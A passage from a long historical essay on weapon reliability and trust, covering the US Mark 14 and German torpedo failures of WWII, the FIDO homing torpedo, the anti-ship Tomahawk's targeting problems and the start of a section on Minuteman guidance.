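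Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of the submarines based in Western Australia in May 1942, organised his own test with a fishing net in Frenchman Bay. On 20 June the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set for 10 feet from a range of 850 yards, and it cut the net at 25 feet. After further shots, the average error was about 11 feet. The Bureau objected that the torpedoes had the wrong trim, meaning their balance in the water. Lockwood modified the practice heads to meet the objection, fired again and got the same result, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, an account by a former commander of the US submarine force. Admiral Ernest King, by then head of the Navy, intervened. On 1 August, after Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, the Bureau informed the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet deeper than set.

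Lockwood needed only a few shots because he was measuring a distance instead of counting successes. An average error of 11 feet is obvious after three or four shots, even if individual torpedoes vary by several feet. But an exploder that fails one time in ten would still work three times in a row 73% of the time.

Captains could correct for the depth error by setting their torpedoes shallower, and this revealed faults in the magnetic exploder, which the error had hidden. Early in 1942 the Bureau had advised crews to aim 10 feet below the keel. Because the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep, they passed 20 feet below it, often too far for the exploder to react, so the attack looked like an ordinary miss. Sometimes a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran underneath instead, but the magnetic exploder still set it off there.

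Torpedoes at the right depth entered a target ship's magnetic field before they reached the hull, and some exploded about 50 feet short. The column of water looked like a perfect hit through a periscope. Submarine crews thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, estimated no more than 2%. On 9 April 1943 the *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range, and her crew heard seven explosions, all of which intelligence later established were premature.

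Lockwood had moved to Pearl Harbor by then. He combined his captains' reports with decoded Japanese messages about torpedoes exploding too early and asked Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, for permission to disconnect the magnetic exploder. Nimitz gave the order on 24 June 1943. (The official history at ibiblio dates the order a month later, but the Naval Institute, Cox and Milford give June.) Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder's development and now commanded the submarines in Australia, was outside Nimitz's authority and kept using it. He wasn't satisfied with the exploder, but he feared that nobody would use magnetic exploders again during the war if his submarines gave them up too. Milford dates Christie's change of mind to December 1943, the Council of American Ambassadors to March 1944.

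With the magnetic part disconnected, every warhead depended on the contact mechanism. On 24 July 1943 Lawrence Daspit of the *Tinosa* stopped a huge Japanese tanker with his first two salvos. He then moved to about 875 yards from the tanker, square to its side, and fired nine more torpedoes, none of which exploded. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where specialists examined it and found nothing wrong.

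At the end of August Lockwood's men fired live torpedoes at the underwater cliffs of the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe until one failed to explode, then recovered it and took it apart, which was rather risky. The mechanism had released the firing pin, but the pin hadn't struck the cap hard enough. They then dropped warheads filled with cinder concrete, with working exploders, from 90 feet onto a steel plate. An object falling from that height lands at

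$$\sqrt{2gh} \approx 23 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 45 knots, close to the speed of a Mark 14. (The official history gives 900 feet, which would mean more than 140 knots and is presumably a slip.) Seven of the first ten exploders failed. When the testers tilted the plate so that the warhead struck a glancing blow, the exploders worked. The mechanism was therefore worst at the square hits that captains had learned to aim for.

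The Pearl Harbor workshops made lighter firing pins to reduce friction. On 30 September 1943, the submarine *Barb* left on patrol with 20 modified torpedoes, almost 22 months after the United States entered the war.

### Why Newport had missed the faults

Money is the usual explanation. A Mark 14 cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter's airframe, and in 1931 the Navy had set aside $143,000 to develop the torpedo. Showing 95% reliability with 59 straight successes would have used $590,000 worth of torpedoes.

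Detecting a gross fault is much cheaper. If 70% of square hits fail, as in the drop tests, three live shots have a 97% chance of producing at least one dud. With only ten drops, seven failures are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 35%, but even then three shots would reveal the problem 73% of the time. A crane, a steel plate and some concrete would have been enough to find the fault without destroying a torpedo. Net firings were laborious and costly, according to the official history, but Lockwood's men needed only a few to expose the depth error. The cost argument is strongest for the magnetic exploder, which needed live shots at real ships in several parts of the world. Japan had a much smaller economy but still fired live torpedoes at target ships, and its torpedoes were reliable.

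Secrecy kept the fleet from testing the magnetic exploder. The Bureau feared that other navies would find countermeasures, so it gave the fleet the Mark 5, a copy without the magnetic part, and kept the Mark 6 in storage. Its staff wrote a manual but locked it in a safe instead of printing it. Vose remembers that the shop where Newport assembled the exploders had painted windows. Submarines received the exploders only in the summer of 1941, and at first only the captain and the torpedo officer were allowed to know how they worked. The fleet had been firing practice torpedoes under ships for years, and using the Mark 6 in those exercises would have provided many trials in different waters at little extra cost. Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders before the war, so the secrecy protected much less than the Bureau thought.

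Newport also judged its own work. From 1923 it was the only American establishment that designed, built and tested torpedoes, and New England politicians wanted to keep the jobs there. According to NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, politics delayed the reopening of a second factory at Alexandria, Virginia, for 11 years. Developers who judge their own weapon have an interest in good results, but even honest developers can make the same mistake in the weapon and in the test. At Newport, the people who failed to see that flowing water would affect the depth gear also failed to see that it would affect the depth recorder used to check it. An outside laboratory might have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to trust the recorder over the nets.

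Secret work did not have to be this isolated. Milford contrasts Newport with the Naval Research Laboratory, which shared its radar work with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937. The Bureau itself brought in three companies to help with its equally secret instruments for aiming ships' guns.

### The Bureau's side

The Bureau had reasons to suspect the crews. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes, while others in the same waters with the same equipment hit with fewer than 10%. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning, when crews had difficulty estimating a target's course and speed or seeing what a torpedo had done. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine failures of the contact exploder in more than 1,800 shots. According to the official history, this report was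 inaccurate, but the Bureau had received it from the fleet.

Even an accurate count of nine would have been a misleading measure of reliability, because most of the 1,800 torpedoes had missed or exploded magnetically and never tested the contact mechanism. The failure rate should be calculated from the much smaller number that struck a hull before anything else had set them off. The differences between captains are better evidence because they show that skill mattered, but they could not show that the weapon was sound. A captain who manoeuvred for a square hit was more likely to get a dud than one whose torpedo struck at an angle.

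The Bureau's attitude also made its evidence less reliable. Captains joked that it defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". When their superiors refused permission to disconnect the magnetic exploder, some did it secretly and, as Cox describes, exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. So some of the reports the Bureau was analysing came from torpedoes that were not set up as recorded. An expert the Bureau sent to Java to examine *Sargo*'s torpedoes installed a gyroscope backwards in one, then blamed the crew for the submarine's misses.

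The fleet was sometimes wrong too. In August 1942 Lockwood believed that the depth correction had solved the problem and would not accept that the exploder was also faulty. Milford thinks the submariners later claimed too much credit. The Bureau had reproduced the contact failures by firing at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay, and it responded quickly once it understood the fault. It also had some reason to think the torpedo was basically good, since the magnetic exploder probably accounted for part of the 1.4 million tons of merchant shipping that American submarines sank before August 1943.

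Rear Admiral William Blandy, who had run the Bureau since before the war, eventually agreed with much of the criticism. In 1943 he told Newport that it could have done most of the necessary work years earlier, even with little money. He accused both Newport and his own Bureau of a "lack of practical appreciation of the problems involved", and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

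### The German torpedo crisis

German torpedoes had nearly the same faults, and the navy knew before the war that they ran too deep. *Wolves Without Teeth* (Wright, 2010) describes net firings in December 1936 in which a torpedo set to run 4 metres deep ran at 6.5. After 68 more shots in June 1937 gave smaller but still significant errors, the navy's torpedo research establishment fitted a new depth spring. The spring worked in 49 follow-up shots with experimental torpedoes. A senior engineer wanted more tests, but Rear Admiral Oskar Wehr, the head of the establishment, overruled him. A clerical error then changed the spring's priority from "top priority" to "when possible", and torpedoes fitted with it didn't appear until January 1939. Net firings that May showed it hadn't solved the problem. Wehr's deputy left him a memo about the results, but neither man passed them to the Torpedo Inspectorate,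 the office above them.

The navy had even less evidence for the pistols. It approved its contact pistol in 1928 after two shots at a suspended plate. Neither torpedo struck the plate, but both glanced off a beam and exploded, so the testers counted the trial as a success. Before delivery, staff checked that each magnetic pistol reacted to a strong field. They fired only two live shots with the magnetic pistol, at old ships in closely controlled conditions. Both worked, but Wehr later explained that they were meant to show the effect of an explosion under a ship, not to test the pistol.

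Germany had a separate trials command for torpedoes, founded in 1937. In February 1938 it tested 27 torpedoes that German ships had brought back from the Spanish Civil War, and 74% failed, mostly because of their engines. Wehr complained that the test conditions were impossible and that the report made the torpedoes look entirely unreliable. The navy improved the engines anyway. But the testers, though independent, did not look closely at how deep the torpedoes ran, because they had no net and their recorder didn't work properly at full speed.

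The failures began as soon as the war started. In October 1939 Günther Prien sank the battleship *Royal Oak* at anchor in Scapa Flow, Britain's main naval base, but most of his first torpedoes produced no explosion. Weapons and Warfare records that by early November Karl Dönitz, the commander of the U-boats, was reporting that at least 30% of torpedoes were duds.

In April 1940, Germany invaded Norway. The *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* records Dönitz's reasoning almost day by day. On 16 April he learned that Prien, whom he considered his best commander, had made eight unsuccessful shots, several of them at anchored transports. Dönitz accepted that some of his captains' shots had missed, but he had chosen his most capable men for these positions, so he concluded that the torpedoes themselves had caused many of the failures.

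Switching between the magnetic and contact pistol settings did not solve the problem. At least nine of 22 recent shots north of latitude 62.5° had exploded early. With the contact setting, a torpedo had to hit the hull, but on 19 April the Inspectorate told Dönitz that electric torpedoes set for 2 metres were running as deep as 4.7, which would take them under a destroyer. "In effect, therefore, the boats are unarmed," he wrote, and he withdrew them from the area. He had changed his orders on depth and pistol settings so often that he worried about confusing the captains.

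On 20 April Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, appointed a commission of inquiry. The courts martial that followed convicted four senior officers, according to Milford. Dönitz was furious when he learned that May how much the torpedo establishment had known since 1936. He himself had been slow to abandon the magnetic pistol. A later entry in the *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* gives his reasons: contact firing had produced almost nothing but failures in October and April, while the magnetic pistol had sunk many ships in the North Sea and the Atlantic. But by June 1940 the U-boats had mostly changed to contact firing, and their results improved.

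Raeder added a correction to the log in February 1942. Investigators had found no marked rise in torpedo failures during the Norwegian campaign, and he attributed the poor results mainly to misses with known explanations, which he put at 41.8%. Small, fast targets, strong escorts and short nights had made it hard to score hits. The torpedoes had also been failing before Norway, so this finding doesn't show that they were reliable, but Dönitz had probably blamed them for too much.

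The last depth fault was found only in January 1942, when Otto Ites, the 23-year-old captain of U-94, inspected his torpedoes at sea. He found excess air pressure in the chamber that held the depth gear. The gear controlled depth by comparing the water pressure outside with the air pressure in this chamber, which had to stay at normal atmospheric pressure. The air pressure inside a submerged U-boat rose as the crew released compressed air, and some of the air leaked into the torpedoes. Ten metres of water adds about one atmosphere of pressure, so an excess of a tenth of an atmosphere would make a torpedo run about a metre too deep. Torpedoes that had not spent days in a submerged boat would not show the fault. Dönitz wrote in his log that trials could hardly ever reproduce real operating conditions.

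### The *Sheffield* and the *Bismarck*

Britain's best-known magnetic pistol failure came on 26 May 1941, when Swordfish torpedo bombers from the carrier *Ark Royal*, looking for the German battleship *Bismarck*, attacked the British cruiser *Sheffield* by mistake. The faulty pistols may well have prevented a disaster by setting off several torpedoes when they hit the sea or the cruiser's wake. *Sheffield* avoided the others.

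*Ark Royal*'s crew fitted contact pistols for the next strike. That evening a torpedo jammed *Bismarck*'s rudders, and British ships sank her the following morning. One successful strike is little evidence of the contact pistols' reliability, but the decision to use them was sensible. Both the airmen and the target's crew had seen the explosions, and because the target was a friendly ship, its crew could report that nothing had hit them. The carrier also had a second type of pistol on board, and the people choosing between the two were about to use them.

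### How long each navy took to believe its crews

After entering the war, the US Navy took almost eight months to admit the full depth error and more than 18 months to disconnect the magnetic exploder in the Pacific Fleet. Germany took less than eight months to open an inquiry, about nine to change mostly to contact firing, and almost 29 to find its last depth fault. The British ship *Ark Royal* changed to contact pistols in a few hours. That isn't really comparable, because it was one ship's decision and the Royal Navy had already been at war for 20 months with magnetic pistols still in use, though Milford says the navy as a whole abandoned them quickly.

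Part of the difference was in how the evidence arrived. American submarines hunted alone on long patrols, and their captains reported weeks later on attacks they had barely been able to see. Off Norway, German captains whom Dönitz knew and trusted reported failures by radio within days of each other. Superiors relieved some American captains of command for poor results before anyone had established that the torpedoes were faulty.

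Who could give orders to the designers also mattered. Dönitz telephoned Raeder, who was in charge of both the U-boats and the Torpedo Inspectorate. Lockwood had no authority over the Bureau of Ordnance, and the Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* says that even King had no direct power over it. When Lockwood complained in Washington in 1943, Blandy, an old friend, asked whether Lockwood's mission included discrediting the Bureau.

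*Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a study from Montana State University, uses the sociology of science to argue that the naval command's denial was inevitable. People tend to trust theories and instruments they have worked with for years, and Newport's faith in its depth recorder fits that account. But the length of the denial varied too much for this to explain everything. The Bureau rejected Lockwood's net firings in June 1942, then acknowledged a 10-foot depth error by 1 August, after King had taken an interest. In 1943, Lockwood didn't wait for Washington to act on the contact exploder. His men tested torpedoes by firing them at a cliff, and about a month later they were sending repaired ones to sea.

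## The homing torpedo of 1943 and the anti-ship Tomahawk of the 1980s

In May 1943, while American submarines in the Pacific were still firing torpedoes with unreliable exploders, US Navy aircraft over the Atlantic began sinking German submarines with a new torpedo that steered itself toward the noise of their propellers. The torpedo's official name was the Mark 24 mine, but its developers called it FIDO. Four decades later the Navy armed its ships with a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could search on its own for enemy ships more than 200 miles away.

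Either weapon could go after the wrong vessel once a crew had released it, and nobody could call it back, so the Navy limited where crews could use each one and against what targets. The torpedo, FIDO, sank 37 submarines under such limits. The anti-ship Tomahawk spent about twelve years in the fleet, and no crew ever fired one at an enemy.

### Steering by sound

FIDO had four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, around the middle of its body: one on each side, one on top and one underneath. Frederick Milford, whose history of American torpedoes continues in the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, explains that the body itself supplied the sense of direction. Noise from the left reached the left hydrophone directly, while the right one lay in the body's acoustic shadow and picked up less. The circuit from Bell Telephone Laboratories amplified the two signals, turned them into steady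 voltages and subtracted one from the other. The rudder angle followed the difference:

$$\delta = k\,(V_R - V_L)$$

A positive $\delta$ turns the torpedo to the right, and $k$ sets how sharply it turns. When the noise came from dead ahead, the two voltages cancelled and the torpedo ran straight. The top and bottom hydrophones controlled its climb and dive in the same way. Their circuit also used readings from a depth gauge and a pendulum, which held the torpedo at a set depth until the noise was loud enough to follow.

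The subtraction is simple, but it was hard to do well with the electronics of 1942. If one hydrophone's amplifier was slightly stronger than the other's, the torpedo would veer toward that side, so early versions used a single amplifier and switched it back and forth between the hydrophones. The torpedo's own noise could also drown out the target's. An electric motor and a speed of only 12 knots kept FIDO quiet, but at that speed it could not catch most surface ships.

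### Two laboratories and a bathtub maker

The Navy had asked the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a body of civilian scientists that organised weapons research, whether such a torpedo was feasible. The NDRC held a meeting on the question at Harvard on 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Two weeks later the participants agreed that the torpedo had to survive a drop from 200 to 300 feet at about 120 knots, run for 5 to 15 minutes and carry 100 pounds of explosive.

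Bell and the Harvard Underwater Sound Laboratory each developed a version and shared what they learned. General Electric made the motors, a bathtub manufacturer made the shells, and another company worked on a smaller torpedo in case FIDO's steering failed. Milford cites an estimate that the competition saved a year.

Between 16 April and 20 October 1942, Bell made 192 test runs in the water, and Harvard made a similar number. The Newport Torpedo Station had fired two live shots with its magnetic exploder before the war. The comparison is a little unfair to Newport, because a live shot destroys the torpedo and a run without a live warhead doesn't. But the homing was the part of FIDO most likely to fail, and the two laboratories could test it repeatedly without a live warhead.

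The runs also showed that the homing system was poor at distinguishing its target from other vessels. Tom Pelick, a torpedo engineer writing for the Naval Submarine League, tells of an early prototype that turned toward a distant fishing boat and disappeared. A fisherman found it on the seabed three years later, after the war, and the homing system still worked.

Bell's engineers froze the design in October 1942, using some features of Harvard's model. Western Electric, Bell's parent company according to Milford, delivered the first production torpedo in March 1943 and had delivered 500 by May. Harvard's team kept testing, now with production torpedoes dropped from patrol aircraft. On 14 May a Navy flying boat sank U-640 with one, 17 months after the Harvard meeting. (Jolie (1978), in *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development*, puts the first success in July, but Milford names both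 the earlier victim and the squadron that sank it.)

According to WW2DB's *Mark 24 file photo*, a page on a hobby history site, the Navy kept the name "mine" partly for secrecy and partly to avoid the Bureau of Ordnance's slow approval process for torpedoes. The second reason is hard to confirm and can't fully explain the name, because the Bureau took part in the project. Pelick records that an officer from the Bureau's mine branch brought the project to Harvard. The Bureau also placed the production contracts. But almost all of the development took place outside Newport, among people who had no earlier torpedo to defend.

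### A ceiling at 40 feet

FIDO's circuit could not distinguish a German propeller from a British one, so the designers used depth to separate friend from enemy. If the torpedo rose above about 40 feet, the depth control took over from the hydrophones and sent it back down. Few ships' hulls reach that deep. The limit also prevented attacks on surfaced submarines, but aircraft already had depth bombs for those. Because the limit was built into the torpedo, it applied even if the pilot had misidentified what was below him.

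A second limit depended on the crews of Allied aircraft, who did not drop FIDO when they were hunting submarines together with surface ships. In the Naval Submarine League's *More on FIDO* (1996), a set of readers' letters, Milford points out that the torpedo was of little use in those hunts anyway, because the ships' propellers diverted it. The Allies therefore lost almost nothing by following this rule.

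The two limits did not eliminate the risk. A homing torpedo once chased the British escort carrier *Biter*, which inspired the line "Biter bitten by FIDO". The ceiling acted on the torpedo's vertical steering, so FIDO could perhaps still follow a ship's noise from below without being able to rise and hit the hull. The ceiling did not protect a friendly submarine at depth, so the crew had to know whose submarine it was attacking. The Royal Navy ran its own safety trials with aircraft in 1943, and The National Archives' *Acoustic homing torpedo* (1943) preserves 17 photographs of them.

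The need for secrecy was a third limit. A U-boat captain who knew about FIDO could have stayed on the surface, above its ceiling, or stopped his propellers. *fido tactic*, a thread on an aviation history forum, describes a strict rule that crews use the torpedo only when the enemy could not see it. The thread also quotes a book by Aaron Hamilton, in which aircraft first drop a 500-pound bomb to force a surfaced U-boat to dive. A forum post is weak evidence, and its writer had not found the bombing tactic described anywhere else. Norman Polmar, a naval historian, says the U-boat command apparently learned of FIDO only after the war.

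Secrecy harmed the FIDO torpedo less than it had harmed the magnetic exploder, because FIDO's developers had tested it in hundreds of runs before crews received it.

### What the operations analysts counted

During the war the US Navy recruited scientists to study combat records and work out which weapons and tactics succeeded, a practice known as operations analysis. *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) describes the methods of the Navy's group. For air attacks, the analysts first calculated what a weapon should achieve, then compared that with what crews reported.

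Their chapter *Attacks by Aircraft* works through an attack from the side with four depth bombs spaced 40 feet apart. If the centre of the submarine lies within an area 160 feet along the aircraft's path and 190 feet across it, the attack succeeds. With typical aiming errors, the chance of being close enough along the path is 0.35 and across it 0.68, so the chance of a kill is

$$0.35 \times 0.68 \approx 0.24$$

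In combat, British depth bombs achieved between 73% and 98% of the kills that such calculations predicted, while American ones achieved between 47% and 65%. The likely reason is that the American bombs exploded too deep. In tests, those set for 25 feet exploded at about 40 feet on average. The Bureau of Ordnance had no comparable prediction for the Mark 14 torpedo, so when captains reported misses, it could blame the captains. Comparing results with an expected kill rate can reveal a shortfall, though not whether the crew or the weapon caused it.

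The analysts also sorted American attacks by what the U-boat was doing at the time. The table combines their figures for July 1942 to July 1943.

| State of the U-boat | Depth-bomb attacks | Sunk or probably sunk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully surfaced | 69 | 23% |
| Partly surfaced | 59 | 5% |
| Submerged for up to 15 seconds | 49 | 4% |
| Submerged for longer | 79 | 1% |

Once a U-boat dived, the aircraft's crew no longer knew where it was. After a minute it could be anywhere in an area of about 270,000 square feet, and the four bombs in the example covered 11% of that area. The delay mattered much less for FIDO, because a U-boat making 7 knots travels about 240 yards in a minute and Polmar gives the torpedo's detection range as roughly 1,500 yards. In an attack on U-1107, he writes, a FIDO entered the water 80 yards from the submarine and apparently failed to detect it, but still hit it after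 running for three minutes.

For FIDO's success rate, 18% is a safer figure than the usual 22%. The 18% comes from 37 submarines sunk in 204 attacks by all Allied forces. Jolie gives the 22%, along with 9.5% for depth charges, but the 22% covers only American attacks, with 31 submarines sunk in 142. That would leave the other Allies with 6 in 62, or about 10%. Jolie attributes the difference to the Americans' better opportunities for training. He may be right, but a Navy study from August 1946 gives 31 as the number of German submarines sunk by all the Allies and 6 as the number of Japanese ones. If the study is right, the 22% was calculated from all the Allies' sinkings of German submarines but only the Americans' attacks.

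The success rate also depends on what counts as an attack. The Allies launched about 340 FIDOs, but Jolie lists only 204 as launches against submarines. Crews presumably dropped many of the rest on things they mistook for submarines. If all 340 count, about 11% sank something. It isn't clear whether the 9.5% for depth charges also leaves out false alarms.

Still, the summary probably understates what FIDO added. Crews used it on submerged boats, while the depth-charge figure includes surfaced ones, which were much easier to hit. Against submerged boats, depth bombs sank or probably sank 3 in 128, or about 2%. Even the strictest count gives FIDO a success rate several times higher. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because the periods differ and crews chose which weapon to drop. The figures also don't show that FIDO should have replaced the depth bomb, since FIDO could not attack fully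 surfaced boats and depth bombs sank 23% of them.

A later mistake made the torpedo look even more effective. Pelick counted the American sinkings twice in his article and arrived at a total of 68 submarines. Milford and Polmar both repeated the number in their letters, and Milford used it to calculate that FIDO had sunk 28% of the U-boats that aircraft destroyed without help from ships. In his later history, Milford counted 37 submarines and put the share at about 15%.

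The Navy needed fewer torpedoes than planned and was satisfied enough to cut its order from 10,000 to 4,000. Success also encouraged some crews to expect too much of homing. Late in the war, American submarines fired 14 Mark 28s, a larger homing torpedo, at ships and scored four hits. Jolie blames poor training and a tendency to believe that a homing torpedo could correct any aiming error.

### The torpedo that could turn back

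Germany fired homing torpedoes from submarines at ships, so the crew's own boat was one of the nearest sources of propeller noise. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, describes the precautions that kept the T5 torpedo of 1943 from homing on the boat that fired it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before its homing system switched on. After firing, the U-boat dived at once and went completely silent.

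Scharre says that two boats, U-972 and U-377, had already sunk after their torpedoes circled back, and that Germany introduced the 400-metre run in response. Both points are uncertain. A submarine sunk by its own torpedo is unlikely to leave a witness, and the book gives the same 400-metre run for the T5's predecessor, which was in use before either loss. There is less doubt about the dive and the silence. Unlike FIDO's ceiling, they depended on a crew under attack remembering to do them properly.

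American engineers built the equivalent protection into the weapon. The Mark 27, a version of FIDO for submarines to fire at escort ships, had a maximum depth instead of FIDO's minimum depth, so it could not dive to the submarine that had launched it. Submarines fired 106 of them and scored 33 hits.

The T5 was less secret than FIDO, and the Allies soon countered it with Foxer, a noisemaker that ships towed behind them to draw the torpedo away. Foxer's noise also revealed the convoy's position to every U-boat in the area.

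### A missile for ships beyond the horizon

The anti-ship Tomahawk entered service on American surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. It carried a 1,000-pound warhead and could fly about 450 nautical miles. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog article based largely on Norman Friedman's book *Network-Centric Warfare*, puts the missile's useful range at about 250 nautical miles, because the missile needed the remaining fuel to search for its target.

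No ship could see that far. The Soviet navy used aircraft to find targets and send corrections to its missiles in flight, but American doctrine ruled this out for submarines, which depended on staying hidden. The US Navy instead combined reports it already collected from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders. Computers used these reports to track shipping across the ocean and estimated each vessel's movement between sightings. A satellite link passed the result to the firing ship, whose crew planned a route likely to bring the missile within sight of its target but not of a merchant ship. In the early 1970s the information typically took several hours to reach the ship, but by the time the missile was in service, the delay was usually less than an hour. The Navy also tried using towed sonar on its ships and submarines to find targets beyond the horizon.

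The missile began a winding search near the target's expected position. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an online technical reference, describes two sensors: a passive receiver that scanned for the enemy's radar signals, and an active radar that locked on to a ship. The receiver was supposed to stop the missile from attacking the first ship it came across. It could help only if the target was transmitting, but a warship that detects an incoming missile usually is. Naval Gazing mentions reports that the receiver recognised only a radar carried by the Soviet *Moskva* class. If true, that would have been a very odd choice, since the class had only two ships.

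*Army of None* calls the anti-ship Tomahawk the first operational fully autonomous weapon, a category that American rules now subject to extra review. Crews aimed a homing torpedo at a particular submarine that somebody had seen or heard, whereas a Tomahawk crew could fire at a stretch of sea where an enemy ship was likely to be.

### How far a ship moves in half an hour

The U.S. Naval Institute gives the Tomahawk's speed as Mach 0.75, which is about 495 knots near sea level. A flight of 250 nautical miles takes half an hour, and a ship at 20 knots moves 10 miles in that time. It has also been moving since the sensor last detected it. For a missile speed $v_m$, a distance $R$, a ship's speed $v_s$ and a report of age $a$, the ship can be as far from its reported position as

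$$r = v_s\left(a + \frac{R}{v_m}\right)$$

If nobody knows which way it went, it could be anywhere in a circle of area $\pi r^2$. The last column below is calculated for a purely illustrative density of one merchant ship per 500 square miles of sea.

| Age of report at launch | Distance moved (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Merchant ships in it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 310 | 0.6 |
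| 1 hour | 30 | 2,800 | 6 |
| 3 hours | 70 | 15,400 | 31 |

An hour's delay triples the distance and makes the area nine times as large. The circle is the worst case, since an estimate of the ship's course would narrow the area, but a captain who thinks an enemy has spotted him has good reason to change course. A search pattern makes up for this uncertainty by covering more sea, but it also takes the missile past more ships that have nothing to do with the war.

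In a 1980s simulation of the problem, 139 missiles hit the intended target 17 times, other enemy ships 53 times and neutral ships eight times, according to Naval Gazing, which doesn't give its source. The other 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended target, but only 12% did. Half the missiles did hit an enemy, which Naval Gazing considers quite respectable, and the threat of attack at any moment from beyond the horizon might have made a Soviet captain more cautious. But about one neutral ship hit for every two intended targets is a lot for a commander to accept. The result must depend heavily on how much neutral traffic the simulation included, so it can't be taken as a forecast for any particular sea.

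Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He wasn't confident about how the situation around the target would change during the flight. The risk to merchant ships might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but he thought a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire in anything less. McGrath also worried about waste, since a ship carried few of these expensive missiles and a search might find nothing. He wanted a radio link to the missile so that people could update or redirect it on the way.

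### Why limits worked for FIDO

FIDO's targets were deeper than nearly everything the Allies didn't want it to hit, and the torpedo could measure depth with a simple pressure gauge. The Tomahawk had no such simple way to identify its targets, because Soviet warships and merchant ships both floated on the surface and reflected radar. The ships' own radar transmissions distinguished them to some extent, but the enemy could switch its radars off.

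Firing the missile only on fresh reports, at shorter range and in empty sea would have made it safer. But it was meant to reach ships that nobody nearby could see, and the Navy already had the Harpoon for shorter distances. *Army of None* gives the Harpoon's range as 67 nautical miles. At the Tomahawk's speed, covering that distance would take eight minutes, during which a ship at 20 knots would move less than 3 miles. Restrictions that made people comfortable with the Tomahawk would therefore have removed most of the reason to carry it. FIDO's limits, by contrast, mainly excluded ships that it was too slow to catch and situations in which it homed badly.

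Users could also learn more about how well FIDO worked than about the anti-ship Tomahawk. Crews dropped hundreds of FIDOs, and analysts could count the results. The Tomahawk had been tested in simulations and launches, including one against the retired destroyer *Agerholm*, but it had no combat record, so a captain in 1985 had little evidence to weigh against his doubts.

The targeting network won more trust than the missile did. During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, coalition navies used it to direct ships and aircraft to suspicious vessels while they enforced the blockade of Iraq. Many officers thought the network's data were too poor for launching a missile, but the data were good enough for deciding which ships to inspect, because a mistake wasted only a few hours of a boarding party's time.

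### Distrust or the end of the Soviet fleet

The Navy retired the missile in 1994. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes its short life to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away. But the large, hostile surface fleet that the missile was meant to sink had disappeared when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Naval Gazing says the Navy discarded the missile quickly after the Cold War ended.

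The timing supports the second explanation. Officers had doubted the missile for most of the 1980s, yet the Navy kept it as long as the Soviet fleet was a threat. The Navy also had a better use for the hardware. Ships had launched 297 land-attack Tomahawks in the 1991 war, and 282 successfully transitioned to flight. Commanders wanted more land-attack missiles, and the Navy converted its anti-ship ones.

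The loss of the Soviet target only partly explains why the Navy gave up the anti-ship Tomahawk. The Navy kept the Harpoon, so it still expected to need a missile against ships, but it could not reliably identify the Tomahawk's targets. McGrath's reluctance also dates from when the Soviet fleet was at full strength.

The two explanations are connected, because officers might have accepted the risk to neutral ships only in a war against the Soviet navy. When that war became improbable, the likely uses left were smaller crises in busy waters, where McGrath thought permission would be hardest to get. Distrust had already ruled out using the missile there, so it no longer had a role.

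When the Navy later wanted a long-range anti-ship missile again, it helped develop one with a range of up to 500 nautical miles. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says the missile has a data link and picks out a "predefined target" from a group of ships, which is much closer to what McGrath had asked for.

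## Nuclear missiles that could not be tested as they would be used

The anti-ship Tomahawk had no combat record, but the Navy could at least test one by launching it at an old destroyer. Nobody could test an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as realistically. That would have meant firing hundreds of nuclear-armed missiles within minutes, over the Arctic, at targets in the Soviet Union. The United States came to rely on ICBMs anyway. By April 1964 it had as many ICBMs on alert as bombers on ground alert, according to the *SAC Missile Chronology 1939-1988*, an official history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated both.

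### Three minutes of guidance

The Minuteman is the solid-fuelled ICBM that became the bulk of the American force. Its engines burn for about three minutes, and its guidance system steers only during that time. The warhead then coasts through space for most of half an hour and falls, with nothing to correct its path. The guidance system therefore has to end the thrust when the missile's position and velocity will carry the warhead to the target.

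As in other inertial systems, the computer works out the missile's position from accelerometers on a platform that gyroscopes hold steady. The accelerometers can't sense gravity, because it pulls equally on the weight inside an accelerometer and on the case around it. The computer has to add gravity from a stored model of the earth's field:

$$a = f + g(x)$$

Here $f$ is the accelerometer reading, $g(x)$ is the modelled gravity at position $x$, and $a$ is the missile's actual acceleration. The computer turns $a$ into velocity and position, then uses the new position to update $g(x)$. It keeps comparing the missile's velocity with the velocity needed to reach the target from that point, and ends the thrust when the two match.

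SAC recorded its first operational test of a Minuteman, in 1963, as a partial success. The third stage stopped thrusting too late, so the re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects the warhead, came down 781 nautical miles beyond the target area.

Much smaller errors also matter. Ignoring the air and the earth's rotation, a missile on the path that needs the least energy travels an angle $\psi$ around the earth, where

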